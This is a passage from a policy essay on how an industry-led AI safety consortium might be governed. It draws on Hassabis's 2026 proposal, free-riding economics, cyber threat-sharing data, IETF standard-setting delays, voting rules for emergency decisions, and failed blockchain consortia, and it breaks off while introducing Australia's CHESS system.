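In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Hassabis proposed a testing body that would answer to the federal government. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as "frontier-class", whatever country it came from. Developers would at first submit such models voluntarily before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the risks became serious enough.

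Hassabis wanted independent experts to hold a majority on the watchdog's board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He hoped the watchdog would be operating by the end of the year. The developers had a recent reason to want fixed rules, because in June the US government had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. With no established procedure to follow, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release.

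Hassabis told Axios that the other leading developers broadly agreed with him, but they disagreed about who should be in charge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States.

#### From federal oversight to a private plan

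At first the developers seemed likely to get a federal overseer. In July, Fortune (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the brokers' regulator FINRA, would also oversee the new body. But the White House's draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already in talks before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called on developers to coordinate testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight.

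The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. Stan reports that, as of late September, nobody had specified what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules. The published accounts name three founding companies but give no terms for a fourth to join.

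Those two gaps matter more now that the plan has no federal overseer. Under Hassabis's proposal, a company that failed the tests would eventually have lost access to the American market. A private authority can withdraw a certificate or expel a member, but these penalties hurt only if customers, insurers or governments care about the certificate. The founders could make it matter by refusing to buy from uncertified suppliers, but rivals would then have good reason to complain about the founders' power.

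#### A government accord with more signatories

On 29 September, five days after the report of the private plan, President Trump announced a voluntary agreement with the industry. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which centres on internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the agreement as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left important questions open.

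One such question is who decides which auditors are independent. The planned authority could decide this, since it would certify auditors. But Meta and xAI would then have to hire auditors approved by a body that three of their competitors founded. They might accept this if independent people controlled certification. If the founders' own staff controlled it, Meta and xAI would be in much the same position as Hapag-Lloyd in 2018.

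#### Meta, smaller firms and open models

The most prominent critic of the authority is Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). About two weeks later, he stood with the other signatories and described the outside audits they expected to undergo. He may object less to audits than to rivals helping to set the rules for them. He may also have preferred the accord because it binds Meta to so little.

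Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who called the large developers a cartel, agrees that AI needs safety rules. The Straits Times quotes him objecting to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Small companies have good reason to raise this concern, because preparing a model for testing may cost a company with 500 employees nearly as much as one with 10,000, and a month's delay hurts a company most when it has only one product.

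Developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, worry more specifically that founders who earn most of their money from closed models could write a rule that looks the same for everyone but that open developers cannot meet. For example, Hassabis would have developers work with the body to fix serious weaknesses found after release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user in an afternoon, but the developer of a downloaded model can only publish a corrected version and can't make anyone install it.

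Hassabis's proposal already addressed some of these complaints. It exempted models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and gave open-source developers a voice on the board. Any organisation could become a "frontier lab" by building a good enough model, and he thought the label would be prestigious. But the exemption would help a start-up only until it approached the frontier, and the body itself would set the threshold. An independent majority on the board would be a much better answer to Gomez. That majority was part of the version with federal oversight, and the founders should say whether they still intend to have one.

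#### Critics who want more than self-regulation

Other critics worry that the authority would be too lenient with its founders. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the public needs some assurance that AI labs will make decisions in the public's interest. A developer that pays for the authority and helps choose its chief executive could press for easier tests whenever its model was about to fail.

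Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits more than a regulator under White House control. The freeze on Anthropic's models lends this some support, since an agency that can block a dangerous model can also block one for political reasons. But his argument supports a private body only if that body is also independent of the companies, and the three companies planning one have not yet shown that theirs would be.

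Gomez fears that the founders will be too hard on their competitors, while Wheeler fears that they will be too easy on themselves. Both risks depend on who can appoint and remove the board. The founders could answer much of the criticism by giving up that power before the first test, when they don't yet know which models will fail.

### Four ways to own a shared body

The founder can keep control, as Maersk and IBM did with TradeLens. This is the fastest way to start, because one or two companies can pay for everything and settle disputes quickly. TradeLens opened in the year it was announced, with data on almost a fifth of the world's containers. An equally owned platform would have needed several carriers to agree before it had any data. Founder control suits tools that rivals can use without revealing anything, such as free software for testing a model, but it suits an incident exchange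 poorly, because each report shows the founder where a competitor's product is weak.

Several companies can instead hold equal shares, so that none can take over and each has a reason to care about the result. But the owners may agree to do only what suits all of them. The head of the shipping consultancy SeaIntelligence gave Jovanovic and colleagues the example of INTTRA, a booking portal that seven carriers founded in 2000. He warned that if carriers have vetoes, some will be satisfied once a platform does the minimum, and nobody can then develop it further. Equal shares also do little for a company that arrives later. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could treat each other fairly and still write rules that suit only the three of them.

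Latecomers can join a non-profit on the same terms as its founders, and no owner profits from the members' data. The non-profit form worked for DCSA and seems the best fit for AI standards and incident sharing. But the legal form isn't enough, because a non-profit that gets 90% of its budget from three companies will find it hard to offend them. It can protect itself by collecting several years' fees in advance, limiting any one member's share of the budget, and letting people outside the industry choose most of the board. Each of these measures makes the body slower or harder to fund, and the founders will have to accept some of this to be credible.

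A government can also run the body. It can require every company to take part, and it can keep each company's information from the others. That makes it the strongest candidate to run a compute registry. Its main weakness is that policy may change with an election, or sooner. Developers may also tell it less about their mistakes if it can freeze their models.

A consortium can start quickly under one founder and become neutral later. One company could lend the staff and computers for the first two years under a contract that transfers the software, data and board seats to a non-profit on a fixed date. The contract has to include that date from the beginning, because a founder who controls a successful body will find reasons to keep it. The other companies should also be able to enforce the transfer in court.

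Founders should also talk to the rivals most likely to refuse to join before they announce anything. Maersk announced its 51% share first, then spent more than a year trying to convince competitors that it would not use that share against them. The founders of the Standards Authority could still ask Meta, Cohere and a few developers of open models what would persuade them to join, and write the answers into the charter before the Authority has a chief executive or a budget to defend.

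## Getting rivals to contribute

The economist Mancur Olson, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), explained why free-riding makes sense for each member of a group even though it hurts the group. A member supplies all of its own contribution but gets only part of the benefit, and it benefits from the others' contributions even if it makes none. Olson concluded that large groups will not act on a common interest unless someone forces the members or rewards them individually, even if they all agree on what they want. Small groups may act, but they usually do too little.

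### Six labs and a shared pool

Suppose six AI labs can each add something to a common pool, such as a set of safety tests. Contributing costs a lab 10 and gives every lab, including the contributor, a benefit worth 4. A lab that contributes alone therefore loses 6. If all six contribute, each receives 24 and pays 10, for a gain of 14. But a lab that holds back while the other five contribute gains 20. Whatever the others do, a lab is better off by 6 if it holds back, so nobody contributes.

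If only contributors can use the pool, a lab that holds back gets nothing, and contributing is worthwhile as long as enough others do it too. But the labs are also competitors, and a lab that helps a rival may lose customers or some of its lead. If that loss is 1 per rival, a lab that helps five rivals gains 9 instead of 14.

| Labs contributing | Gain to each contributor | Gain if each rival helped costs 1 |
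|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −6 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 14 | 9 |

In these figures, the labs are equals. A leading lab might learn little from the others and value each rival's contribution at only 1. It would then gain 4 from its own contribution and 5 from the other five, but give up 10 and lose another 5 by helping its rivals. Joining would leave it 6 worse off, so it would stay out.

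The other five can carry on without the leader and gain 6 each. With the leader in the pool, they would gain 9 each, a total increase of 15, while the leader would lose only 6. They could therefore pay it to join. If each gave up 2, perhaps through higher fees that let the leader join free and cover some of its costs, the leader would gain 4 and each of the others would gain 7 instead of 6.

Many real contributions cost far less than 10 because the lab has already done the work for itself. A lab has to investigate its own accidents anyway, so the added burden of sharing its findings is some staff time to write the report, plus whatever its rivals gain from reading it. Rivalry and embarrassment are probably bigger obstacles to such reports than effort.

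### When the largest member pays for everyone

Olson thought a group could get what it wanted without any agreement if one member valued it enough. In the example, if a contribution were worth 12 to one lab, that lab would contribute regardless of what the others did, and the other five would each gain 4 without contributing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and suggested it could help explain why large countries pay so much of the cost of NATO and the United Nations. The large member has little power to make the others contribute, because if it threatens to cut its own contribution, they know it would hurt itself most.

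So a leading lab might pay most of the shared cost, or it might stay out. Olson's distinction between two kinds of shared goal helps predict which. Firms that lobby for a tax cut welcome every new supporter, because one firm's lower tax bill doesn't raise another's. In their market, the same firms want fewer competitors, because they compete for the same sales.

AI safety work can protect every lab or give one lab an advantage over its rivals. A lab loses nothing when a warning it shares helps its rivals stop someone from building a biological weapon, and it may avoid the crackdown that would follow an attack. But a method that makes a model reliable enough for banks to buy is worth more to a lab if its rivals don't have it. A leading lab has good reason to help fund shared warnings and keep the method to itself. A consortium's founders should start with dangers that would hurt the leading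 lab even if they came from a competitor's model if they want it to join.

### Three ways contributions add up

In the six-lab example, every contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* describes two other possibilities, drawn from the economist Jack Hirshleifer, and illustrates all three with city walls. A wall's strength may depend on the total work of its builders. If attackers can choose where to climb, it depends on the wall's lowest point. If a city has several walls, one behind another, its safety may depend only on the highest.

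Suppose three labs contribute 6, 3 and 1 units of effort. The total is 10, the best effort is 6 and the weakest is 1. One more unit from the last lab raises the total to 11 and leaves the best effort at 6, but doubles the weakest to 2.

Varian worked out who contributes when two parties benefit from the same system and choose their efforts separately. If the system depends on their total effort, or only on the best effort, the party with more to gain relative to its costs does all the work. If it depends on the weakest effort, neither party has a reason to do more than the other, so the one with less to gain relative to its costs sets the level for both. In this last case, a larger group is less reliable when its members' costs differ, because it is more likely to include a member with high costs.

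Experiments support part of this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found that people free-rode least when the result depended on the weakest contribution and most when it depended on the best one. They also note that people free-ride far less in practice than traditional theory predicts.

Incident reports come closest to a shared good whose value depends on the total contributed, since each new report adds to what everyone knows. The fit is loose because reports overlap. The tenth account of the same jailbreak adds almost nothing, while the first account of a new one may be worth more than all the other reports that month.

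For evaluation tools, the quality of the best one usually matters more than the number contributed. If one lab has an excellent test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, five mediocre tests of the same thing add little. But different dangers need different tests, and a test becomes unreliable once its questions end up in training data, so a shared pool of tests needs more than one good contributor. A consortium could pay the best-placed lab to write each test, which would probably work better than asking every lab for the same number of tests.

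Coverage of a compute registry depends mostly on the weakest contribution, because a developer who wants to hide a large training run will look for a data centre that doesn't report. But a gap is dangerous only if it is big enough to hold such a run, and a registry that missed a tenth of the world's computing power could still help a government estimate how fast the industry was growing. The experiments on free-riding give little reassurance here, because their subjects all gained when the weakest contribution rose, while a company with something to hide gains nothing from a complete registry.

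### Two models of firms that share security information

In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), where firms in a sector warn each other about cyberattacks. Economists soon asked whether firms would have a reason to use them.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each protect a set of data. A firm's risk of a breach falls when it spends more on security, and also when its partner spends more and passes on part of what it learns. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rivalry, so neither firm profits from the other's breaches, and they assumed that sharing itself costs nothing.

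In the simplest case, a euro's worth of information from a partner protects a firm as well as a euro of its own spending. Suppose two firms would each spend €10 million alone, and they agree to share a quarter of what they learn. Each then spends €8 million and receives information worth €2 million, so both are as safe as before and each saves €2 million.

But either firm can save money by breaking the agreement. If it stops sharing, its partner has to go back to spending the full €10 million. The firm that stopped still receives a quarter of its partner's work, now worth €2.5 million, and can cut its own spending to €7.5 million. Withholding saves money even though the two don't compete, because a partner that gets no help does more work for the other to read. Gordon and colleagues show that if each firm chooses how much to share, neither shares anything.

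A firm spends less on its own security when a partner's shared information makes its next euro of spending less useful, and it can end up either more or less safe. In one numerical example, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56 units, and its risk of a breach rises by about 4%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. That should worry anyone designing a body for AI safety, since the public would bear much of the loss from an AI disaster and would get none of the money saved.

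*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that sell competing products. The firms decide how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, then set their prices. A firm that shares information risks a leak that would drive away customers. But Gal-Or and Ghose also assume that customers trust a firm more, and so buy more from it, when they know a competitor is helping it prevent breaches.

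With that assumption, sharing by one firm leads the other to share more and to invest more in security. Large firms gain the most. Sharing is also more valuable where the products are close substitutes, because it eases the pressure on both firms to cut prices. This last result is surprising, and it depends heavily on how customers respond. If one firm's sharing reduced demand for the other's product, neither would share at all. Firms also have less reason to share if doing so lowers a rival's cost on each sale, since the rival can then undercut them. Gal-Or and Ghose also take a preliminary look at unequal firms and find that the more efficient one may have less reason to share, like the leading lab in the example.

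It is hard to say which model fits AI developers better. A hospital choosing between two AI systems might trust both more if it knew their developers warned each other about failures. But a developer that sells itself as the safe choice loses that advantage when its rivals become just as safe.

Which lab should commit first depends on the choice of model. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms share more when one commits before the other, because the second follows. Varian finds the opposite when the outcome depends on members' total effort. In that case, a keen member that moves first may commit to doing nothing and leave the work to a less keen one, so he would have the less keen member move first. To see which model fits, a founder could run a small trial and check whether the other members send more or fewer reports after the largest one has sent many.

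### What participants in cyber exchanges contribute

Gal-Or and Ghose, like Gordon and colleagues, called for careful studies of what firms really share, but good evidence is still scarce. Jin, Kim and colleagues point out in *Sharing Cyber Threat Intelligence* that few studies have examined how well shared threat data helps to stop attacks. Nobody seems to have published how many ISAC members submit reports and how many only read them. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said their company told an ISAC about security incidents, while about 48% said it told no one. They don't say how many of those companies belonged to an ISAC, so the survey can't be used to estimate the rate of free-riding among members.

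Better numbers exist for Automated Indicator Sharing, a free exchange that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run since 2016. It is not an ISAC, but ISACs, companies and governments can join it. Participants send each other "indicators", which are computer-readable technical signs of an attack. The figures below come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the US Department of Homeland Security's inspector general (DHS OIG).

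| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Half the participants left between 2020 and 2021, but the volume fell by less than a fifth, so most of those who left had probably been sending little. The next year the number of participants fell by only 15, but the volume fell by 92%, mainly because one federal agency that had been sending about nine million items stopped.

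The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cybersecurity platform that had joined in March. It supplied 89% of everything in the collection open to all participants and 83% of the collection for federal agencies. This looks like Olson's case of a large member providing most of a shared good, though the platform may have sacrificed little, because it passes on data that its own customers submit and each extra indicator probably takes it very little extra work.

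These numbers measure volume, and a million stale internet addresses may be worth less than one good warning. DHS OIG (2022) had already found that CISA made limited progress in improving the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020, while participation grew. It is also unclear how much participants valued the exchange. In the latest review, the inspector general's staff asked 135 of them for their views and only ten replied, though those they interviewed said it was useful. Some of the decline may also have been CISA's fault, since it had no strategy to recruit and keep organisations that supply data, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

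Participants can also hold information back without leaving. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, tested this among security companies. They submitted program files containing network addresses they could recognise later, and watched where those addresses turned up. Once information spread, someone almost always acted against the threat. But some companies passed on only part of what they extracted and others delayed it by hours or days, neither of which would show up in a count of submissions.

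Other evidence is more encouraging. Gillard et al. studied 39,639 threat events that 485 organisations contributed to a platform run by Luxembourg's computer incident centre, an average of about 82 each. They found that collaboration brought economies of scale in the time it took to describe a threat fully. Their sample includes only contributors, so it doesn't show how many other organisations only read. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, in *Helping hands*, tracked a volunteer group that attracted more than 4,000 members during the Covid-19 pandemic, far more than Olson's theory would predict. But joining was easy, and most members may not have contributed.

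Competing security firms have found it harder to keep sharing threat information. Daniel (2025) writes in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge* that the industry has struggled to sustain high-quality sharing at scale under competitive pressure. He says this even though he runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which such firms share, and so has an incentive to present sharing as a success.

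### Remedies, and how members get round them

The most direct remedy is to give only contributors access. Olson called this kind of benefit a selective incentive because it rewards only the members who help. The labs can also make their pledges depend on each other's, as the owners of a transaction platform can. But Olson pointed out that if everyone has to sign, any one member can hold out for a bribe. In the six-lab example with rivalry, the labs can solve this by having the pledges take effect once four of them have signed. The leading lab then can't block the others, and no lab that signs can lose.

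A member can get around the rule by contributing once and reading for years, or by learning the contents from a supplier or a newly hired employee. The rule can also make everyone less safe, because a lab that hasn't contributed may never hear about a dangerous flaw and may then have an accident that also hurts the labs that withheld the warning. An exchange could send urgent warnings to every developer and reserve the detailed analysis for contributors, although that would give a reluctant lab less reason to join.

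Requiring a minimum number of reports stops members from relying on one old contribution, but it also encourages low-value reports. A lab that owes ten reports a year can split one incident into ten, or send failures that researchers have already published. The recipients could rate each report on whether it was new, correct and early enough to use. With only six labs, though, two of them could agree to rate each other's reports highly, so the exchange's staff should check a sample.

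Anonymous reporting helps when companies worry more about embarrassment than about the work of reporting. It doesn't address their reluctance to help rivals, who can use a report without knowing who wrote it. Anonymity also makes free-riding harder to detect and lets a lab send a vague report that nobody can question. Because there are so few frontier developers, the details of an incident will often identify the lab anyway. A reasonable compromise is for the consortium's staff to know who sent each report but remove the lab's name before sharing the report.

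That works only if members trust the staff. Gal-Or and Ghose recount that in 2003 a British security firm, NGSS, cut ties with CERT, a US government-sponsored centre for reporting security flaws. NGSS claimed that CERT had passed the firm's reports to third parties, including potential competitors. The exchange should therefore tell members in advance who will see a report, and give them a way to check afterwards who saw it.

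Paid staff who collect reports make contributing easier. If they interviewed a lab's engineers and wrote the reports, the lab's effort in the example might fall from 10 to 3. Without rivalry, the lab would then contribute even if nobody else did, because its own contribution is worth 4 to it. But if it still lost 5 by helping five rivals, contributing to an open pool would leave it 4 worse off overall, so staff work best together with an access rule. A reluctant lab can still send a lawyer to the interview instead of the engineer who saw the failure.

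A legal duty to report reaches companies that no reward would persuade, so it is the best fit for a compute registry. Varian's analysis suggests how to set the penalty. When the outcome depends on everyone's total effort, he would fine the party that could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost, and set the fine equal to the other parties' losses. When it depends on the weakest effort, a court should set a standard of care and make only those who fell below it pay. Under that standard, a data centre that reported properly would owe nothing if someone hid a training run elsewhere.

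Companies can evade a duty by reading its definitions narrowly, splitting a training run so that each part stays below the threshold, or moving the run abroad. Avoiding incident reports is easier still, because a company that doesn't investigate a failure may never learn anything it has to report. A law that covers incidents should therefore also require companies to keep records of how their models behave and to let inspectors examine a sample.

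## Setting rules for joint decisions

Companies that pay for a shared body and send it their data will want a say in what it does. The founders have to settle how much agreement each decision needs, which may differ for approving a budget, admitting a new member and issuing an urgent warning.

Under unanimity every member has a veto, which reassures a company that fears its rivals will outvote it. A supermajority rule, such as one requiring two-thirds of the votes, prevents one or two members from blocking a decision and a bare majority from forcing one through. Founders can also weight votes by each member's fees or sales. This keeps large members interested, but it may accidentally give one of them a veto, since under a two-thirds rule any member with more than a third of the votes can block a decision.

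Members can instead give decisions to people who don't work for them. They might appoint an independent board and leave it to its own judgement, or set a budget and let a chief executive run the body within it. Many bodies will need a mixture, in which staff decide which reports to circulate, the board sets the budget, and members vote only on the charter.

### What a veto costs

If each of 12 members accepts a proposal with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all 12 accept is 0.9¹², or 28%. The chance that at least eight accept is over 99%.

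| Members | All accept | At least two-thirds accept |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 53% | 98% |
| 12 | 28% | 99.6% |
| 20 | 12% | 99.8% |

If the 12 members voted on a new version every month with the same odds, a proposal would take three and a half months on average to pass unanimously. With an eight-vote rule, it would almost always pass in the first month. The eight-vote rule would still stop most unpopular proposals, since eight or more members would agree only 19% of the time if each were as likely to reject as to accept.

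In practice, companies in the same industry read the same evidence and often want the same things, so their votes tend to be correlated, which makes unanimity more likely. Suppose each member accepts the easy half of proposals with probability 0.99 and the contentious half with probability 0.81. The average is still 0.9, but all 12 members now accept a proposal 48% of the time. The chance of getting at least eight votes falls slightly, to 97%.

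Members' interests can also conflict. When they divide a bill or choose between two companies' technologies, one member's gain is another's loss. If every proposal leaves one or two of the twelve members worse off, and those members vote no, no proposal will pass unanimously, although each can still get eight votes. A member with a veto may also hold out for a concession, as Olson warned. The 28% is therefore probably too low for routine business and too high for questions on which members' interests conflict.

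### How commercial interest slowed internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary organisation that writes many of the internet's technical standards, offers unusually good data on such conflicts. Anyone can submit a draft to one of its working groups. The group then needs "rough consensus", meaning support from well over half of the active participants, as judged by its chair. A steering group reviews the result and hears appeals.

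*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) studied 2,601 drafts considered by 249 IETF working groups between 1993 and 2003. As the internet was commercialized over those years, the share of IETF participants from the private sector rose from about 50% to over 80%. Simcoe measured this share for each group from the e-mail addresses on its mailing list and called it the "suit-to-beard" ratio.

Commercial groups might be slow simply because they handle harder technology. To allow for this, he compared standards with documents that the IETF publishes without endorsing, such as advice on how to implement a standard. Those documents go through the same review, often in the same group, but companies have little reason to fight over them.

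Each percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the unendorsed documents. The full 30-point rise added almost eight months, and the average standard took 774 days. Other versions of the analysis gave 4.2 to 12.3 days per point, or roughly four to twelve months in total. The effect was largest in areas where companies were inventing new products. The journal version, *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), also links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain.

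The comparison is imperfect because authors sometimes moved a contested standard to the unendorsed track, though correcting for this made the estimated effect larger. All the groups also worked by rough consensus, so the study can't show how much time a majority vote would have saved.

In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because each member sponsors a proposal and the proposals improve while the talks continue. The talks go on too long only if winning is worth much more than losing and the winner can't easily compensate the losers. An AI body could make compensation easier by settling several questions together, so that a lab that loses on one can win on another.

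*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) models disputes in which nobody can offer a concession. It treats them as a war of attrition, in which the side that waits longest wins. Waiting can favour the better proposal, but sometimes an immediate random choice would be better for everyone. The paper also considers a neutral outsider who breaks the deadlock without knowing which proposal is better. A charter could name such a person and the date from which they can decide.

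The IETF has kept slowing down. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* that the time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Private-sector participation had already passed 80% by 2001, so it could rise by at most 20 points, which at 7.8 days a point would explain at most about 156 of the 701 extra days. Competition may have become fiercer without changing that share, but McQuistin and colleagues also found that standards had become more complex, which is at least as plausible a cause.

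A demanding review may block good proposals as well as delay them. *Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2018) estimates that 60% of IETF proposals are good enough to publish, but that only a third of those survive. Both later studies had other aims, so neither confirms or refutes the 7.8-day estimate.

### Whether deadlock closed the ledger consortia

Governance deadlock occurs when members cannot agree on a decision that the consortium needs in order to function. Futurum Group's *HSBC, IBM, and SocGen Backed Blockchain Company we.trade is Now we.broke* blames something similar for we.trade's failure, asserting that the company never appointed a chief executive and was "run as a committee". But GTR had reported the departure of we.trade's chief executive the year before the insolvency. The commentator had worked at IBM's blockchain business, which may have made it easier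 to blame the company's structure than its technology.

Futurum Group contrasted we.trade with Marco Polo, which it said was "thriving" because experienced executives had the freedom to run it. Marco Polo was insolvent within a year. Christory and colleagues, who interviewed experts and surveyed consortia in 2020, ranked governance as important, but less important than having a business problem worth solving. They had also named we.trade and Marco Polo among the more successful consortia, so outside impressions of which consortia were well run deserve little weight.

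Owners' refusal to pay is the better-documented problem, and it occurred at we.trade, B3i and Contour. It fits the definition of deadlock, but a different voting rule might not have helped. A majority of shareholders can approve a new share issue but cannot make the others buy shares. we.trade's last funding round went ahead without half of its banks, so the reluctant ones either had no veto or chose not to use it. At Contour, the banks disagreed internally as much as they disagreed with each other.

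Former executives' explanations are consistent with this. Wegner blamed Contour's failure on a lack of time, and Sutter blamed Marco Polo's on a lack of demand. The warning that vetoes could limit a shipping platform to the minimum came from an outside consultant.

Showing that a voting rule caused a consortium to close would require its shareholder agreement, which specifies whose consent each decision needed, and board minutes that record a blocked proposal. The case against we.trade's committee is based on neither. Founders should still avoid vetoes, because of the arithmetic and the IETF's experience, but should not expect a better voting rule to keep a consortium funded.

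### Joining, changing the rules and leaving

The Frontier Model Forum has an executive director and an operating board of representatives from its members. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of them work in policy or public affairs. On an earlier version of its mission page, the Forum promised an advisory board with people from universities and civil society, but the current version doesn't mention one.

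The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* lists three criteria for joining. A company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and commit to taking part and paying for at least three years. The safety record includes review processes that could delay or stop a release. Payment is easy to check, but somebody has to judge whether a safety record is good enough. If rivals make that judgement, a rejected company will suspect their motives, so an independent panel should decide and give written reasons.

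The charter should also state the grounds for expulsion, which might include leaking another member's report or knowingly sending a false one. The accused member should not vote, and expulsion should not require the other members to be unanimous, because a single ally could then block it.

Changing a consortium's scope should require more votes than an ordinary decision, because members joined for the original purpose. Standards bodies face a similar problem with patents. Delimatsis, Kanevskaia and Verghese explain in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* that members must observe a body's patent policy to take part, and that the policy may change. Members should have time to leave before a new rule binds them.

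The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has not yet settled its scope. In late September its working group had not decided whether the authority would run tests itself, according to Li Jia of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Until the scope is settled, other companies can't tell what they would be joining.

Members should keep ownership of the data they contribute and license the body to use it for stated purposes. The body can own the software it pays for, as long as members can keep using it if the body closes.

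A member that leaves should give notice, pay its fees until the notice ends, and keep other members' secrets afterwards. A fair compromise on its past reports is to return the raw records and keep the anonymised findings that other members already rely on. Members would share less in the first place if they could never take anything back, but one departure might ruin an incident database if the leaving member could withdraw all its reports.

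The consortium also needs rules for closing down, because a liquidator will look for assets to sell to repay creditors. A buyer can do no harm with a rulebook like the one Contour bought from we.trade, but could do great harm with a list of unrepaired weaknesses in AI models. The charter should forbid the sale of such records and name a successor to hold them. The directors should start the closure while the consortium can still pay for the transfer, for example when it has enough money left to cover six months' costs.

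A successor can keep a shared project running when its manager shuts down. The Frontier Model Forum's founding members and several philanthropists had paid for the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund managed by the Meridian Institute. When the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, the Forum took over the fund, and in November it awarded eleven grants worth more than $5.2 million. The Forum's founders already knew the fund, which probably made the handover easier. The successor to an incident database should likewise know the records before taking them over.

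### Deciding within days whether a capability is dangerous

Suppose a lab discovers that its newest model can help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen. The shared body has days to decide whether to warn other labs and ask the lab to withdraw the model. Directors would ordinarily wait for a meeting and consult their employers before voting. If a six-member board required unanimity, and each member had an independent 90% chance of voting for the right decision, the board would fail to reach it almost half the time. The model would stay in use whenever the board failed to decide.

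An emergency power lets a small panel act first and has the board review its decision later. Suppose the panel has five experts, who each independently recognise a real danger 80% of the time and wrongly flag a harmless capability 10% of the time.

| Votes needed to act | Real dangers caught | Harmless capabilities flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 41% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 8% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.9% |
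| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.001% |

A veto is especially harmful here, because a panel that had to be unanimous would miss two-thirds of real dangers. Two votes might be enough for a confidential warning, which does little harm and can be retracted. Withdrawing a model harms its developer much more, so three votes would be more reasonable. These figures are optimistic, because experts who read the same test results may all make the same mistake. At least one of them should run separate tests.

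The charter should list the measures the panel may take and specify when each expires. A withdrawal could lapse after fourteen days unless the board renews it by a supermajority. That limits the effect of a mistaken withdrawal, but a dangerous model would return to use if the board deadlocked. If the withdrawal instead lasted until the board lifted it, rivals on the board could keep a competitor's product off the market. Independent directors should therefore decide whether to extend a withdrawal. The developer should give them evidence but have no vote.

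Members can make the panel's work easier by using ordinary votes to set thresholds in advance. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published a paper on emerging industry agreement about biological risk, including when a model's abilities may call for further assessment or stronger safeguards. With an agreed threshold, the panel would only have to judge whether a model had crossed it, though it would still need discretion for unforeseen dangers. Members also have to agree in advance to obey the panel, because a lab that can ignore the panel's decision still has a veto.

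## Checking the lessons against shared bodies that lasted

we.trade, B3i, Marco Polo, Contour, TradeLens and Libra all built their systems on shared ledgers. If they closed because ledgers are slow, expensive or unnecessary, AI labs can learn little from them about consortia. The six had other things in common too, such as members who competed with each other, and it is tempting to blame those. But SWIFT's members compete as well, and it has lasted more than fifty years. A trait is a likely cause of failure only if the bodies that lasted lacked it or found a way to cope with it.

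To judge the technology by itself, it helps to look at a ledger that no consortium owned.

### A ledger with one owner and plenty of money

The Australian Securities Exchange (ASX) runs CHESS, a system more than 25 years old that records who owns Australian shares and exchanges shares for money after each trade. ASX began looking for a replacement in 2015 and chose a shared ledger, which it built with the software company Digital Asset.

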